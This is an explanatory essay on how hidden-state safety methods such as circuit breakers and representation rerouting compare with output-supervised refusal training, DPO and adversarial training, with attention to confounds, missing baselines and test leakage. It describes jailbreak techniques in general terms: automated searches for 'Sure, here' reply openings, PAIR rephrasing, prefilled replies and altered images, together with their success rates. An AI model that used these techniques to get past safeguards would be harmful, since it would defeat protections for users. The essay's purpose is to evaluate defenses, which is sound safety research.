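# Baselines and confounds in comparisons of hidden-state and output-supervised safety training

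## Training on outputs, training on hidden states, and how safety is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to write by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, including plenty that developers don't want repeated. Before release, developers train the model further, on much less data, to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or fraud. Most of this safety training supervises the model's output by supplying the reply it should give and adjusting the model until it gives that reply. In 2023 and 2024, researchers also began to supervise the model's hidden states, the numbers inside it, as it processes harmful text.

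The papers that introduced hidden-state training methods mostly report that these methods hold up better under attack than output-supervised training and reduce the model's usefulness less. It is harder to tell whether training on hidden states is itself better, because the models in these comparisons tend to differ in several ways at once.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta that many of the experiments use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Within a layer, one component mixes in information from earlier tokens and another transforms each token's vector separately. The layer then adds the results to the vector that came in. A token's vector after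 a given layer is its hidden state, or activation, at that layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process, and the user sees only the tokens.

Training changes a model's weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. Safety methods differ in what they compute the loss on.

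### Losses on output tokens

Refusal fine-tuning is the simplest way to train on outputs. The developer pairs harmful requests with written refusals, and the loss at each token of the refusal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. Preference optimization uses a safe and an unsafe reply to the same request and trains the model to make the safe one more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the version most often used as a baseline.

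Adversarial training adds an attacker to the loop. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built a model called R2D2 this way from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. They kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 training steps they took eight prompts from the pool and let an automated attack improve them against the model as it then stood, before computing three losses. Writing $f(t \mid x)$ for the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with text $t$, the first two are

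$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f(t_{\text{harmful}} \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log f(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x).$$

The away loss is 2.3 when the model gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 when that probability is 0.01. The toward loss falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely. The third loss is an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, which protects the model's general ability.

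Each of these losses depends only on the probabilities of output tokens. Training still changes the hidden states, since the weight updates reach every layer, but the loss does not specify how. This is the basis of the case for training on hidden states directly. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that output supervision teaches the model to enter a refusing state but leaves the harmful states intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. It adds that many different attacks must all lead to the same kind of harmful internal state, which makes that state a better target than any list of attacks. This is a plausible account of why the two kinds of training might differ, but it does not settle whether they do, because an output loss could also disturb the harmful states.

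### Representation rerouting, step by step

Zou and colleagues based their method, representation rerouting (RR), on this argument. In their tests, RR cut the average attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 38.1% to 3.8%. The models it produces are usually called circuit breakers.

Circuit breaker training needs two sets of text. The first, the circuit breaker set, contains harmful requests with harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a model that has no safety training. Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, and text that triggers a refusal does not bring out the activations the method targets. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from part of the set and kept the harmful answers. This step lowered the average success rate over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

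The model should stay the same on the second set, the retain set, which contains ordinary instruction-following conversations and harmless questions that look dangerous. For Llama 3, the set also included refusals. When Zou and colleagues left the refusals out, the attack success rate fell further, to 0.6%, but the model's general ability declined.

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other gets small trainable matrices (LoRA adapters) in its layers up to layer 20. Only those matrices change. Both copies process the same text, and the losses compare their activations at layers 10 and 20.

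On harmful text the comparison uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The rerouting loss is

$$L_s = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{original}}, h_{\text{new}})\big),$$

where $h$ is the activation and ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that vectors had only two components and the original activation on a piece of harmful text were (1, 0). Early in training the new activation might be (0.8, 0.6). The cosine is 0.8, so the loss is 0.8 and training keeps turning the vector. At (0, 1) the loss reaches zero. Had the vector swung slightly past the perpendicular, to a cosine of −0.1, the loss would still be zero and nothing would push it further. Without the ReLU, training would go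 on rewarding the model for turning the activation all the way round.

On the retain set the loss is the straight-line distance between the two activations, the L2 norm of their difference:

$$L_r = \lVert h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert_2.$$

The same move from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) gives a retain loss of about 0.63, and any movement makes this loss greater than zero. Doubling a vector's length doesn't change the cosine, but the retain loss includes the full change. The rerouting loss therefore doesn't limit the length of activations on harmful text, and Zou and colleagues observed that this length often rose dramatically.

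The total loss at step $t$ of $T$ is $c_s L_s + c_r L_r$, with

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

For Llama 3, $\alpha$ was 10 and training lasted 150 steps. Rerouting starts with nearly all the weight. By step 75 the rerouting and retention coefficients are 7.5 and 2.5, so a cosine of 0.8 on harmful text contributes 6.0 to the loss and a drift of 0.63 on harmless text contributes about 1.6. Both coefficients are 5 at the last step. The schedule thus breaks the harmful activations first and then puts more weight on repairing everything else, though retention never outweighs rerouting.

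An earlier method, RMU, pushes activations on harmful text toward one fixed random vector. When Zou and colleagues tried that loss on Llama 3, training failed to converge. Activation consistency training (ACT) pulls the activations on a disguised request toward those on the plain one, rather than pushing activations away. A counterpart, BCT, applies the same idea to the text of the answers.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) and *BarrierSteer* (2026) each propose a newer method that works on activations, and both still include circuit breakers among their baselines. The settings vary, and *BarrierSteer* applies the rerouting loss only at layer 20, so "circuit breaker" in a results table refers to a pair of losses more than to a fixed training setup.

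### Why the replies fall apart

The rerouting loss doesn't depend on what the model replies. It penalizes one direction and is equally low for every perpendicular direction, and there is no reason for an arbitrary perpendicular direction to correspond to a sensible next word, let alone a polite refusal. The adapters also stop at layer 20, so the layers above are still those of the original model, and on harmful text they now receive vectors unlike any they received in training. As a result, the reply is often incoherent, with a fragment repeated over and over or disconnected words. Zou and colleagues report that under attack, the model commonly starts a harmful answer, then lapses into meaningless text before it reveals anything useful. They mention steering the activations toward a refusal, or toward the end-of-text token, as an alternative for later work.

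In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced RepBend, which drives activations on harmful text away from their original values. It also makes the activations on different harmful prompts resemble one another, to produce a single, stable, refusal-like response. Another term acts on output probabilities for harmless text, so RepBend is not purely a hidden-state method. On Llama 3, only 3 of 320 harmful prompts produced garbled text. They found more garbled text with Mistral and under attacks with access to the model's internals, and they conjecture that a model with weaker initial safety training needs larger changes to its activations.

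An incoherent reply to a harmful request may be as safe for the user as a refusal, but it is difficult for researchers to score because scoring tools were mostly built to tell refusals from answers.

### How an evaluation runs

Most evaluations follow the pipeline that HarmBench standardized. The benchmark has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image. Mazeika and colleagues reserve 100 for tuning and 410 for the final test.

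An attack first turns each behaviour into one or more prompts. The simplest "attack" just asks. Others search automatically for text that makes compliance more likely, have a second language model rephrase the request, or write the opening words of the model's reply for it. Next, the model under test replies to each prompt. A judge model then labels each reply as harmful or not. The judge in HarmBench is a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for the purpose, and it counts a clear attempt as a success even when the answer is wrong, so that a model gets no credit for safety merely because it is incompetent. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that draw a harmful reply:

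$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x'_i, y),$$

where $x'_i$ is the reply to the $i$-th prompt, $y$ is the behaviour, and $c$ is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. Twelve harmful replies to 320 prompts make 3.75%.

Small choices in this pipeline can change the ASR considerably. Mazeika and colleagues found that reply length alone could move it by up to 30% under the cruder scoring of earlier work, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

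A model that refused everything would score a perfect zero, so a serious evaluation also tests capability and over-refusal. Capability tests check whether the model can still perform ordinary tasks. MMLU, for instance, is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations that another model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, grades out of ten. Over-refusal tests use harmless requests, often ones that sound alarming, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops. Zou and colleagues counted refusals on 500 ordinary user requests by searching for typical refusal phrases, a method that doesn't count gibberish as refusal. For the circuit breaker models, they therefore also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability.

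The table shows why all three scores are needed. It gives some of Yousefpour and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B. The harmful requests have no attack applied.

| Model | ASR on HarmBench requests (lower is safer) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.19% | 92.0% | 7.84 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 1.56% | 90.8% | 6.88 |
| DPO | 3.13% | 28.4% | 7.54 |
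| Circuit breaker | 3.75% | 89.2% | 7.74 |

On the first column alone, both output-supervised methods beat the circuit breaker. But the DPO model refused most of the harmless requests, and refusal fine-tuning lowered the MT-Bench score by nearly a point. The first column is also less decisive than its decimals suggest, because the three trained models' counts are only 5, 10 and 12 replies out of 320. In *Position*, a critique of safety evaluations, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) note that the usual datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. They calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

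### Arms, baselines and confounds

Each row of the table is an arm, one of the training conditions in the experiment. A baseline is an arm that a new method is compared against. It may be the unmodified original model or the best competing method. Beating the original model shows that the new method has an effect, but only beating a strong competing method shows that it improves on what already existed.

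A confound is a difference between the arms of a comparison, other than the one under study, that could itself produce the result. Suppose a town compares two driving schools by their pass rates, and the school with the higher rate enrols mostly people who grew up driving tractors. Its teaching may be excellent, but we cannot tell from the pass rates, because its pupils would have done well anywhere.

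A formatting default can confound safety research. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, under several reasonable set-ups. The attack succeeded on 77% of prompts with Meta's recommended chat format and on 85% with the default format of a popular software library. If those scores had come from two differently trained models, the eight-point difference would have looked like an effect of training.

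The arms in the table also differ in more than the loss. Yousefpour and colleagues trained the refusal arm only on the safe part of their data and the DPO arm on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, each for a single pass, while the circuit breaker arm ran for 200 steps. The refusal arm also had half the learning rate of the other two. The starting model matters too. DPO with the same settings on Mistral 7B left the model answering 99.6% of the harmless requests and 25.63% of the harmful ones. So the 28.4% in the DPO row could come from the loss, the data, the length of training or the starting model.

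## What a comparison can show: the better model, the better recipe or the better training signal

The four possible explanations for that 28.4% matter to someone deciding whether the next safety method should train on hidden states, because that decision depends on why one model refuses more often than the other. Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore the explanations.

Papers on safety training often draw three conclusions from one table of results, although each needs a different experiment. The model claim is that one released model is safer than another. The recipe claim is that one whole training procedure beats another with equal resources. The signal claim is that supervising hidden states instead of outputs causes the gain.

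### What has to be equal

A claim that one model is better concerns two particular sets of weights, so only the tests have to be equal. Both models must face the same harmful requests and the same attacks, with equal effort spent on each attack, and the same judge model must label the replies. Both must also take the same capability and over-refusal tests. How the models were trained doesn't affect this claim, so the one that tests as safer is still the safer one to deploy, even if it had ten times as much safety data.

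A recipe includes the loss, the training text, the number of steps, which weights may change and any attacker in the training loop. All of these may differ between the arms of a recipe comparison, because the developer is choosing between whole recipes. The arms must have the same starting model and budget, which covers computing time, the cost of collecting text and the number of settings the researchers try. Yousefpour and colleagues found that DPO had very different effects on Llama 3 and Mistral, which suggests that results from a single starting model are weak evidence for a recipe.

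Of the three claims, only the claim that one training signal is better needs arms that differ in the loss alone, because it is a claim about cause. The arms must share the starting model, the text, the trainable weights and the number of steps. The researchers must also search equally hard for good settings for each loss and run the same tests on every arm. Any other difference is a confound.

Matching the training text this strictly would be a mistake when the claim is that one recipe is better. A hidden-state method's advantage may be that it can use raw harmful text, which is cheap to generate, while its rival needs a carefully written refusal for every request. Giving both methods the same text would then hide that advantage from a developer who cares about cost.

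A new model can be much safer than the old one even if the hidden-state loss used to train it contributed little. Suppose a team takes a model with an ASR of 40% and trains it further with a hidden-state loss on several thousand new harmful examples, and the ASR falls to 5%. The new model is safer, so the model claim holds. If refusal fine-tuning on the same examples would have reduced the ASR to 8%, then 32 of the 35 percentage points came from extra safety training on fresh text, and the hidden-state loss added three. If refusal fine-tuning would have reduced the ASR only to 30%, the hidden-state loss added 25. A results table with only the old and new models would be identical in both cases.

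### The arms of the circuit breakers paper

The 2024 circuit breakers paper by Zou and colleagues set the pattern for the field, so it is the obvious place to apply the distinction between a better model, a better recipe and a better training signal.

The main experiment compares six models. Two are existing chat models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and two more are the same models after representation rerouting. The fifth is R2D2, which the table's caption describes as "SFT-only", meaning that it had supervised fine-tuning on example conversations but not the preference optimization that often follows. The sixth is Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations.

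| Arm | Starting point | Average ASR (lower is safer) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Average on six knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | unmodified | 76.7% | 7.60 | 65.4 |
| R2D2 | Mistral 7B base model | 31.7% | 6.00 | 61.2 |
| Mistral with rerouting | Mistral 7B Instruct | 9.8% | 7.53 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | unmodified | 38.1% | 8.05 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 with rerouting | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3.8% | 8.00 | 68.3 |
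| Cygnet | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.8% | 8.21 | 71.9 |

Each average ASR covers nine attacks and one condition in which the researchers made the request directly. Rerouting cut the average by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3, while MT-Bench scores fell by less than 1% on both. R2D2 had a lower ASR than the rerouted Mistral in two of the ten conditions, the automated search attack used in R2D2's training (7.8% against 11.2%) and translated requests (4.7% against 7.3%). The rerouted Mistral had the lower ASR in the other eight, several by a wide margin.

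Zou and colleagues give good grounds for their claim about which model is better. They used HarmBench's judge model and then checked its verdicts by hand across ten conditions and six models. They reported how often the models refused harmless requests, including the increase that rerouting caused, and they included the results in which R2D2 did better. They also published their code, so other teams can train circuit breakers. The choice of attacks could still skew the averages, but the ranking is credible for these six models under these tests.

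Cygnet has the best numbers in the table. Its ASR is nearly fifty times lower than Llama 3's, and its MT-Bench score is higher. But it is the least informative arm about causes, because it mixes several methods and its results could come from any of them or from the combination. The comparison supports only the claim that Cygnet is the better model.

Zou and colleagues ran two similar but smaller experiments. In one, they gave 133 harmful requests with pictures to a model that accepts images. When they altered the pictures to provoke compliance, the original model complied with 91.0% of the requests and the rerouted model with 14.3%. In the other, they asked Llama 3 to carry out 100 harmful actions by calling software functions, and forced it to begin its reply with the call. The original model complied with 82% and the rerouted model with 14%. The only other baseline in both experiments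 was a prompt telling the model to avoid harm, which did little to prevent compliance in these conditions (96.2% and 78%). Neither experiment included a model with additional output-supervised safety training.

### The missing arm

The main experiment also lacks that arm. To support the claim about the training signal, Zou and colleagues would have needed to train Llama 3 8B Instruct further on the same harmful material with an output loss, then compare the result with the rerouted model. They would have needed to do the same for Mistral.

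In their table, Zou and colleagues label the columns for both unmodified models "Refusal Trained", which suggests that each one represents output-supervised safety training. The label fits Llama 3, which Meta trained to refuse, but is misleading for Mistral. Zou and colleagues write in an appendix that Mistral 7B "is not trained with refusal mechanisms", and Mazeika and colleagues likewise write that its training included no specific safety measures, although it does refuse the most blatant requests. The 76.7% therefore shows how a model with hardly any safety training behaves under attack. Improving on it shows that rerouting works, but reveals little about how rerouting compares with refusal training.

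On Llama 3, Zou and colleagues applied rerouting on top of Meta's refusal training and included refusals in the retain set. They therefore tested circuit breaking as an addition to refusal training, although their abstract presents it as an alternative to refusal training and adversarial training. Both arms start from the same model, but the comparison is confounded because only the rerouted arm received extra safety training on new text.

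Write $x$ for the ASR that the missing arm would have had on Llama 3. The total drop then splits into two parts:

$$38.1 - 3.8 = (38.1 - x) + (x - 3.8).$$

The first bracket is the improvement that further output-supervised training on the new text would have achieved. The second is the additional improvement from the hidden-state loss, which is what the signal claim is about. The experiment measures their sum, 34.3 points, but not $x$. If $x$ were 30, the hidden-state loss would account for 26 of those points, and if $x$ were 6, about two. If $x$ were below 3.8, the output loss would have done better.

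Refusal fine-tuning and DPO did well on plain requests in Yousefpour and colleagues' tests, so we shouldn't assume that $x$ is high. But those results don't settle whether it is, because rerouting is meant to help most under attack.

To choose their loss, Zou and colleagues did run experiments of the right form, training versions of each model that differed in the loss and measuring the attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks. On Llama 3, rerouting had an ASR of 2.5%, and a loss that pulls the activations toward a new random vector at every step had 9.7%. Both scored 8.0 on MT-Bench. On Mistral, RMU had a lower ASR than rerouting (2.8% against 7.0%), but it lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.1, while rerouting kept it at 7.5.

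Every loss in these trials acts on hidden states. Adding refusal fine-tuning or DPO would have done much to test the claim about the training signal. The hidden-state losses also gave quite different results. On Llama 3, the ASR after training with one was almost four times the ASR after training with another. A fair test would therefore compare a specific hidden-state loss with a specific output loss, and one such pair would not be enough to show which family is better.

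Retraining an output-supervised baseline is practical. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduced ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse even when a refusal-related feature is removed from its activations. For comparison, the researchers ran the official code for R2D2 and for a second adversarial training method on the same mixture of refusal data and ordinary conversations that they used for ReFAT. This removed training text as a difference between the methods, but they kept the default settings for the two baselines, so the search for good settings may not have been equal.

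### Where R2D2 came from

R2D2 is the only example of adversarial training in the circuit breakers paper. It scores 6.00 on MT-Bench, against 7.60 for Mistral Instruct, but the gap can't be attributed to adversarial training alone because R2D2 wasn't trained from Mistral Instruct. Mazeika and colleagues started from the Mistral 7B base model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as a chat assistant.

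Mazeika and colleagues built R2D2 with the training code for Zephyr, a chat model built from the same base model. Zephyr's developers first used supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a large set of conversations, and then DPO on pairs of better and worse answers. Mazeika and colleagues added their adversarial losses to the first stage and left out the second because their work was an initial investigation. R2D2 therefore had to learn to hold a conversation in the same 500 steps in which it learned to resist attacks, whereas rerouting began with a finished assistant and only had to preserve it.

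A better reference for R2D2 would be the same base model with the same conversational training and no adversarial losses. The closest match is in *Zephyr* (2023), the paper that introduced the chat model. There, Mistral 7B scored 6.64 on MT-Bench after one pass of supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, with no further training. Adding one pass of DPO raised the score to 7.00, and the released Zephyr, with three passes of DPO, scored 7.34.

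The gap of 1.60 between Mistral Instruct and R2D2 then splits in the same way as the ASR did:

$$7.60 - 6.00 = (7.60 - 6.64) + (6.64 - 6.00) = 0.96 + 0.64.$$

By this estimate, adversarial training lowered R2D2's score by about 0.64 points. The other 0.96 points are the gap between Mistral Instruct and a base model with light conversational training. Rerouting started from Mistral Instruct, the higher-scoring of the two, so this confound favours the hidden-state method.

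The split is only rough, since the numbers come from different papers. Mazeika and colleagues reported an MT-Bench score of 6.5 for Mistral Instruct, while Zou and colleagues reported 7.60 for the same version. That difference is larger than either share of the gap. Small changes in ordinary training also move the score. In the *Zephyr* experiments, another pass of supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers, with no safety training, lowered it from 6.64 to 6.19. The 0.64 could plausibly be half or twice as large. Still, 1.60 seems to overstate how much adversarial training lowers the score.

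The awkward comparison of R2D2 with Mistral Instruct on MT-Bench began with Mazeika and colleagues, whose scores put the two models half a point apart. They chose Mistral Instruct because the released Zephyr had been trained with DPO and R2D2 hadn't. Their warning that the scores of Zephyr and R2D2 were "not exactly comparable" also applies to Mistral Instruct and R2D2.

The starting point probably affects the ASR too, though it is harder to tell by how much. Mazeika and colleagues put 200 standard harmful requests to Mistral Instruct and Zephyr without any attack. Mistral Instruct complied with 46.0% and Zephyr with 83.0%. The two chat models share a base and neither had specific safety training, so the 37-point difference came from how their developers had taught them to chat. The gap between R2D2 and the rerouted Mistral in the circuit breakers paper is 22 points, and some of that may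 come from their different starting points. If R2D2's conversational training left it closer to Zephyr than to Mistral Instruct, this would also favour rerouting. Mazeika and colleagues didn't report an ASR for the base model with supervised fine-tuning alone, which would have settled the point.

R2D2 and rerouting started from different models, so comparing them can't show which recipe is better. R2D2 also used far more computing time, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction from the starting models. Ranking the two recipes would require running both on Mistral Instruct, or both on the base model, with equal computing time.

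### Internal control and external supervision

Zou and colleagues claim that their training signal is better when they discuss capability. They note that rerouting barely lowers scores on the capability tests, while adversarial training lowers them considerably. They credit this result to "focusing on internal control over external supervision", which they say gives more targeted and fine-grained control over the model. The argument needs several premises, and some are much better supported than others.

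The claim that rerouting preserves capability holds up well. After rerouting, Mistral lost 0.9% on MT-Bench and Llama 3 lost 0.6%, and their averages over the six knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed. Scores on individual tests changed a little more. On HellaSwag, which asks the model to pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, Mistral dropped from 84.8 to 82.6 and Llama 3 from 78.6 to 76.8. Mistral gained 1.2 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

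The argument also depends on adversarial training having damaged Mistral. Zou and colleagues report a decline of over 8% on MT-Bench, but the scores in their table, 7.60 and 6.00, differ by 21%. The smaller figure may have come from the older scores of 6.5 and 6.0, which would give a similar result. Neither model was trained from the other, so the difference between their scores is not a decline.

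The knowledge and reasoning scores support the same conclusion. R2D2 averages 61.2 and Mistral Instruct 65.4, but most of the gap comes from TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. R2D2 scored 45.5 on it and Mistral Instruct 66.8. On the other five tests the two average 64.4 and 65.2, and R2D2 is ahead on two of them, including MMLU. If adversarial training had reduced the model's abilities in general, the losses ought to be spread more evenly. Differences in the models' conversational training could explain the pattern at least as well.

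If the comparison is meant to show which training signal is better, R2D2 has to represent output supervision as a whole. But it is a single model from a first attempt. Mazeika and colleagues, who built it, found that its main weakness was that it improved least against attacks unlike the one in its training loop, and they suggested training against several kinds of attack. Zou and colleagues are right that R2D2 generalizes poorly, which is evidence against adversarial training with one attack. It has less bearing on preference optimization, refusal fine-tuning with varied data, or adversarial training with a broader set of attacks.

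The two arms differed in where the loss applies, which is the difference that matters according to the last premise. They also had different starting models, harmful text, numbers of steps and trainable weights, and only R2D2 had an attacker in its training loop. Any of these could contribute to the gap in capability or in ASR. The experiment can't separate their effects, so "internal control" is one of several candidate explanations.

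Zou and colleagues have more direct evidence about what happens inside the model. They gave Llama 3 the opening of a harmful answer and compared its activations with and without circuit breakers, token by token. At layer 5, below the layers that the loss targets, the activations differed little. From layer 10 upward they diverged, often before the model had generated any text. In one variant of the test on Mistral, they diverged only after the model had begun to write. So rerouting changes the hidden states as its designers intended.

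The activation measurement is a necessary part of the case that hidden-state supervision is the better training signal, but Zou and colleagues compared the circuit breaker only with the model it came from, not with an output-supervised model. They could have tested their claim that output supervision leaves the harmful states intact by training Llama 3 with a refusal loss on the same text and plotting its activations alongside the others.

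## Giving both methods the same training data

The circuit breaker set used for rerouting Llama 3 consists of harmful answers. Refusal fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever answers it trains on, so running it on this set would teach the model to comply with harmful requests. A researcher would have to replace each harmful answer with a refusal, and then the two methods would no longer train on the same text.

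### Three meanings of "the same data"

When researchers report that two arms had the same training data, they may mean that both used the same harmful requests, that both used the same texts, including the answers, or that both received the same amount of supervision, counted in examples, tokens or training steps. Two arms can match in one of these senses but not in another because each method uses a different part of a harmful exchange.

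| Method | Text used for one harmful request | Where the loss applies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tuning | The request and a refusal | Tokens of the refusal |
| DPO | The request, a refusal and a harmful answer | Tokens of both answers |
| Rerouting | A harmful answer, with or without the request | Activations on all of that text, at layers 10 and 20 |
| BCT | The disguised request and the model's own answer to the plain one | Tokens of the answer |
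| ACT | The plain request and the disguised one | Activations on the tokens with which both prompts end, at every layer |

Suppose a user requests a phishing email, the refusal is 20 tokens long and the harmful answer is 300. On Llama 3 8B, refusal fine-tuning trains on 20 token probabilities. Rerouting trains on the activations of at least 300 tokens at two layers, or at least 600 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. ACT uses much less of the text, because it compares activations on the tokens that end both the plain and the disguised request, and the two may share no other wording. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) puts this shared ending at about six tokens, mostly formatting markers that close the user's message and open the reply. Over 32 layers, that makes about 192 vectors.

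Supervision on token probabilities and supervision on hidden-state vectors have no common unit, so researchers cannot make the amounts exactly equal. They can train both methods on the same number of requests for the same number of passes, and report how many tokens each loss covers.

Matching the texts looks feasible. On Llama 3, Zou and colleagues trained rerouting on both harmful answers and refusals. DPO uses both too, so it is a closer match for rerouting than refusal fine-tuning is. Another candidate is negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of harmful answers and needs no refusals. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried NPO as a baseline because it had done well in Yousefpour and colleagues' tests, but after much tuning they couldn't get it to work on their own benchmarks and left it out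 of their results.

### How much the safety text matters

Two experiments that changed the safety text and kept the method fixed suggest that the choice of text can have a large effect, so it matters that both methods are trained on the same data.

Zou and colleagues split their harmful text into six categories, trained a separate circuit breaker on each, and tested every model on every category. The models resisted attacks best in the category they had trained on. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, also gave more protection in other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. The protection from the rerouting loss therefore depends on the training text. If one method's text covers more of the test's subjects than the other's, that method has an advantage unrelated to whether its loss applies to hidden states or outputs.

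*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) covers the same issue for output-supervised training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The researchers measured how vulnerable each model was to each prompt and correlated the results between pairs of models. The correlation was 0.256 lower (interval 0.235 to 0.278) for models from the same training run with different safety data than for models from different runs with the same safety data. Changing the data therefore altered which prompts succeeded more than changing the run did.

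Nearly all of that shortfall came from one set of test prompts, WildJailbreak, where the correlation was lower by 0.464. On jailbreaks written by people, the correlation was 0.048 higher for models with different safety data. The researchers added this split after seeing the results, and tested only one alternative set of safety data on three base models. The correlations also concern which prompts break a model, and these can change without changing its ASR. Still, if the arms of a comparison have different safety data and the test contains only a few kinds of prompt, the results could easily reflect how well each arm's data matches the test.

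### Test material in the training set

In the extreme case, the training data contain test questions or close variants of them, so a good score partly reflects memory. This is called leakage. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research on language models, reports leakage in 57% of the papers it examined. The researchers also trained a model to spot security flaws in code, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the test set to its training data. The score rose almost linearly with the share leaked. The size of the effect may differ for refusing harmful requests, but the result gives no reason to think that a small leak is harmless.

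To limit leakage from HarmBench, which supplied their test requests, Zou and colleagues deleted any generated training sample with a BLEU score above 0.3 against one of HarmBench's standard behaviours. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words and short phrases two texts have in common. They set a stricter limit of 0.1 for their test of harmful software actions. The filter catches copies and light rewording, but not requests for the same thing in other words. For example, "How do I open a locked door without the key?" and "Ways to get past a lock after losing your keys" have almost no phrases in common, so one would stay in the training data if the other were a test request. Zou and colleagues don't report how many such pairs remained. Any that did would favour rerouting over the unmodified Llama 3, which had no training on that text.

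Zou and colleagues did not keep their over-refusal training data separate from test data in the same way. The harmless but alarming questions in the retain set came from XSTest, a standard over-refusal test with 250 such questions. They measured over-refusal on WildChat instead, so their own figures avoid this leak. But anyone who later tests their circuit breakers on XSTest is testing them partly on training data. If the output-supervised models were not trained on XSTest, that comparison favours the hidden-state method.

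The target phrases that attacks use can leak into training, just as test questions can. Many automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply with a set phrase, and nearly all the phrases supplied with HarmBench begin "Sure, here". A model that has learned to avoid this opening will resist those attacks, whether or not it would resist others. Beyer and colleagues point to R2D2, whose training loop used an attack of this type. In the circuit breakers paper, that attack had an ASR of 7.8% against R2D2, while PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, had an ASR of 59.9%. This leak favours the output-supervised model, but only against attacks that use the same targets.

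Beyer and colleagues cite their own experiment as evidence that leakage inflates measured robustness. They gave a range of models one harmless request, for a blog post explaining how to train a language model with a popular software library, and calculated each model's loss on a reply that starts with "Sure, here's" and repeats the request. The loss varied widely and was extremely high for several safety-trained models, including the circuit breakers and two models adversarially trained by perturbing the numbers inside the network instead of the words of the prompt. Beyer and colleagues think the likely cause is that the safety training data contained answers with the same opening.

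The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one it is cited for. It shows that the safety-trained models disfavour a particular opening even when the request is harmless, which would make attacks that aim for that opening look weaker than they are. It doesn't compare the ASR of a model trained on the test requests with that of a model trained on other requests, so it doesn't measure how much leakage lowers the ASR. It also uses only one prompt, which is weak evidence. Both a hidden-state method and methods with output losses are affected, and the experiment doesn't show which kind of method gains more.

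As a remedy, Beyer and colleagues propose that each benchmark have separate training and test portions, and that its maintainers regularly release new test requests. Using two benchmarks with different names isn't enough, since some share requests. For example, they note that the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench overlap with those in the older AdvBench.

### One set of prompts, two losses

Irpan and colleagues come closest to changing only the loss. They introduced ACT and compared it with BCT, an existing output-supervised method. Both methods use pairs of prompts, in which one is a plain request and the other is the same request with an addition that should make no difference, such as a role-playing story or the user's opinion. Both train the model to match, on the altered prompt, its own behaviour on the plain one.

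For BCT, the original model first writes an answer $y$ to the plain prompt. Training then raises the probability of that answer after the disguised prompt, with the same token-by-token loss as refusal fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x_{\text{disguised}},\, y_{<t}\big).$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the model refuses the plain request, the target is a refusal that no person has to write.

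ACT skips the answer. Both prompts go through the model, the plain one through a frozen copy of the original, and the loss is the average squared distance between the two sets of activations:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{disguised}}) - h_{\text{original},t,l}(x_{\text{plain}})\big\rVert^2.$$

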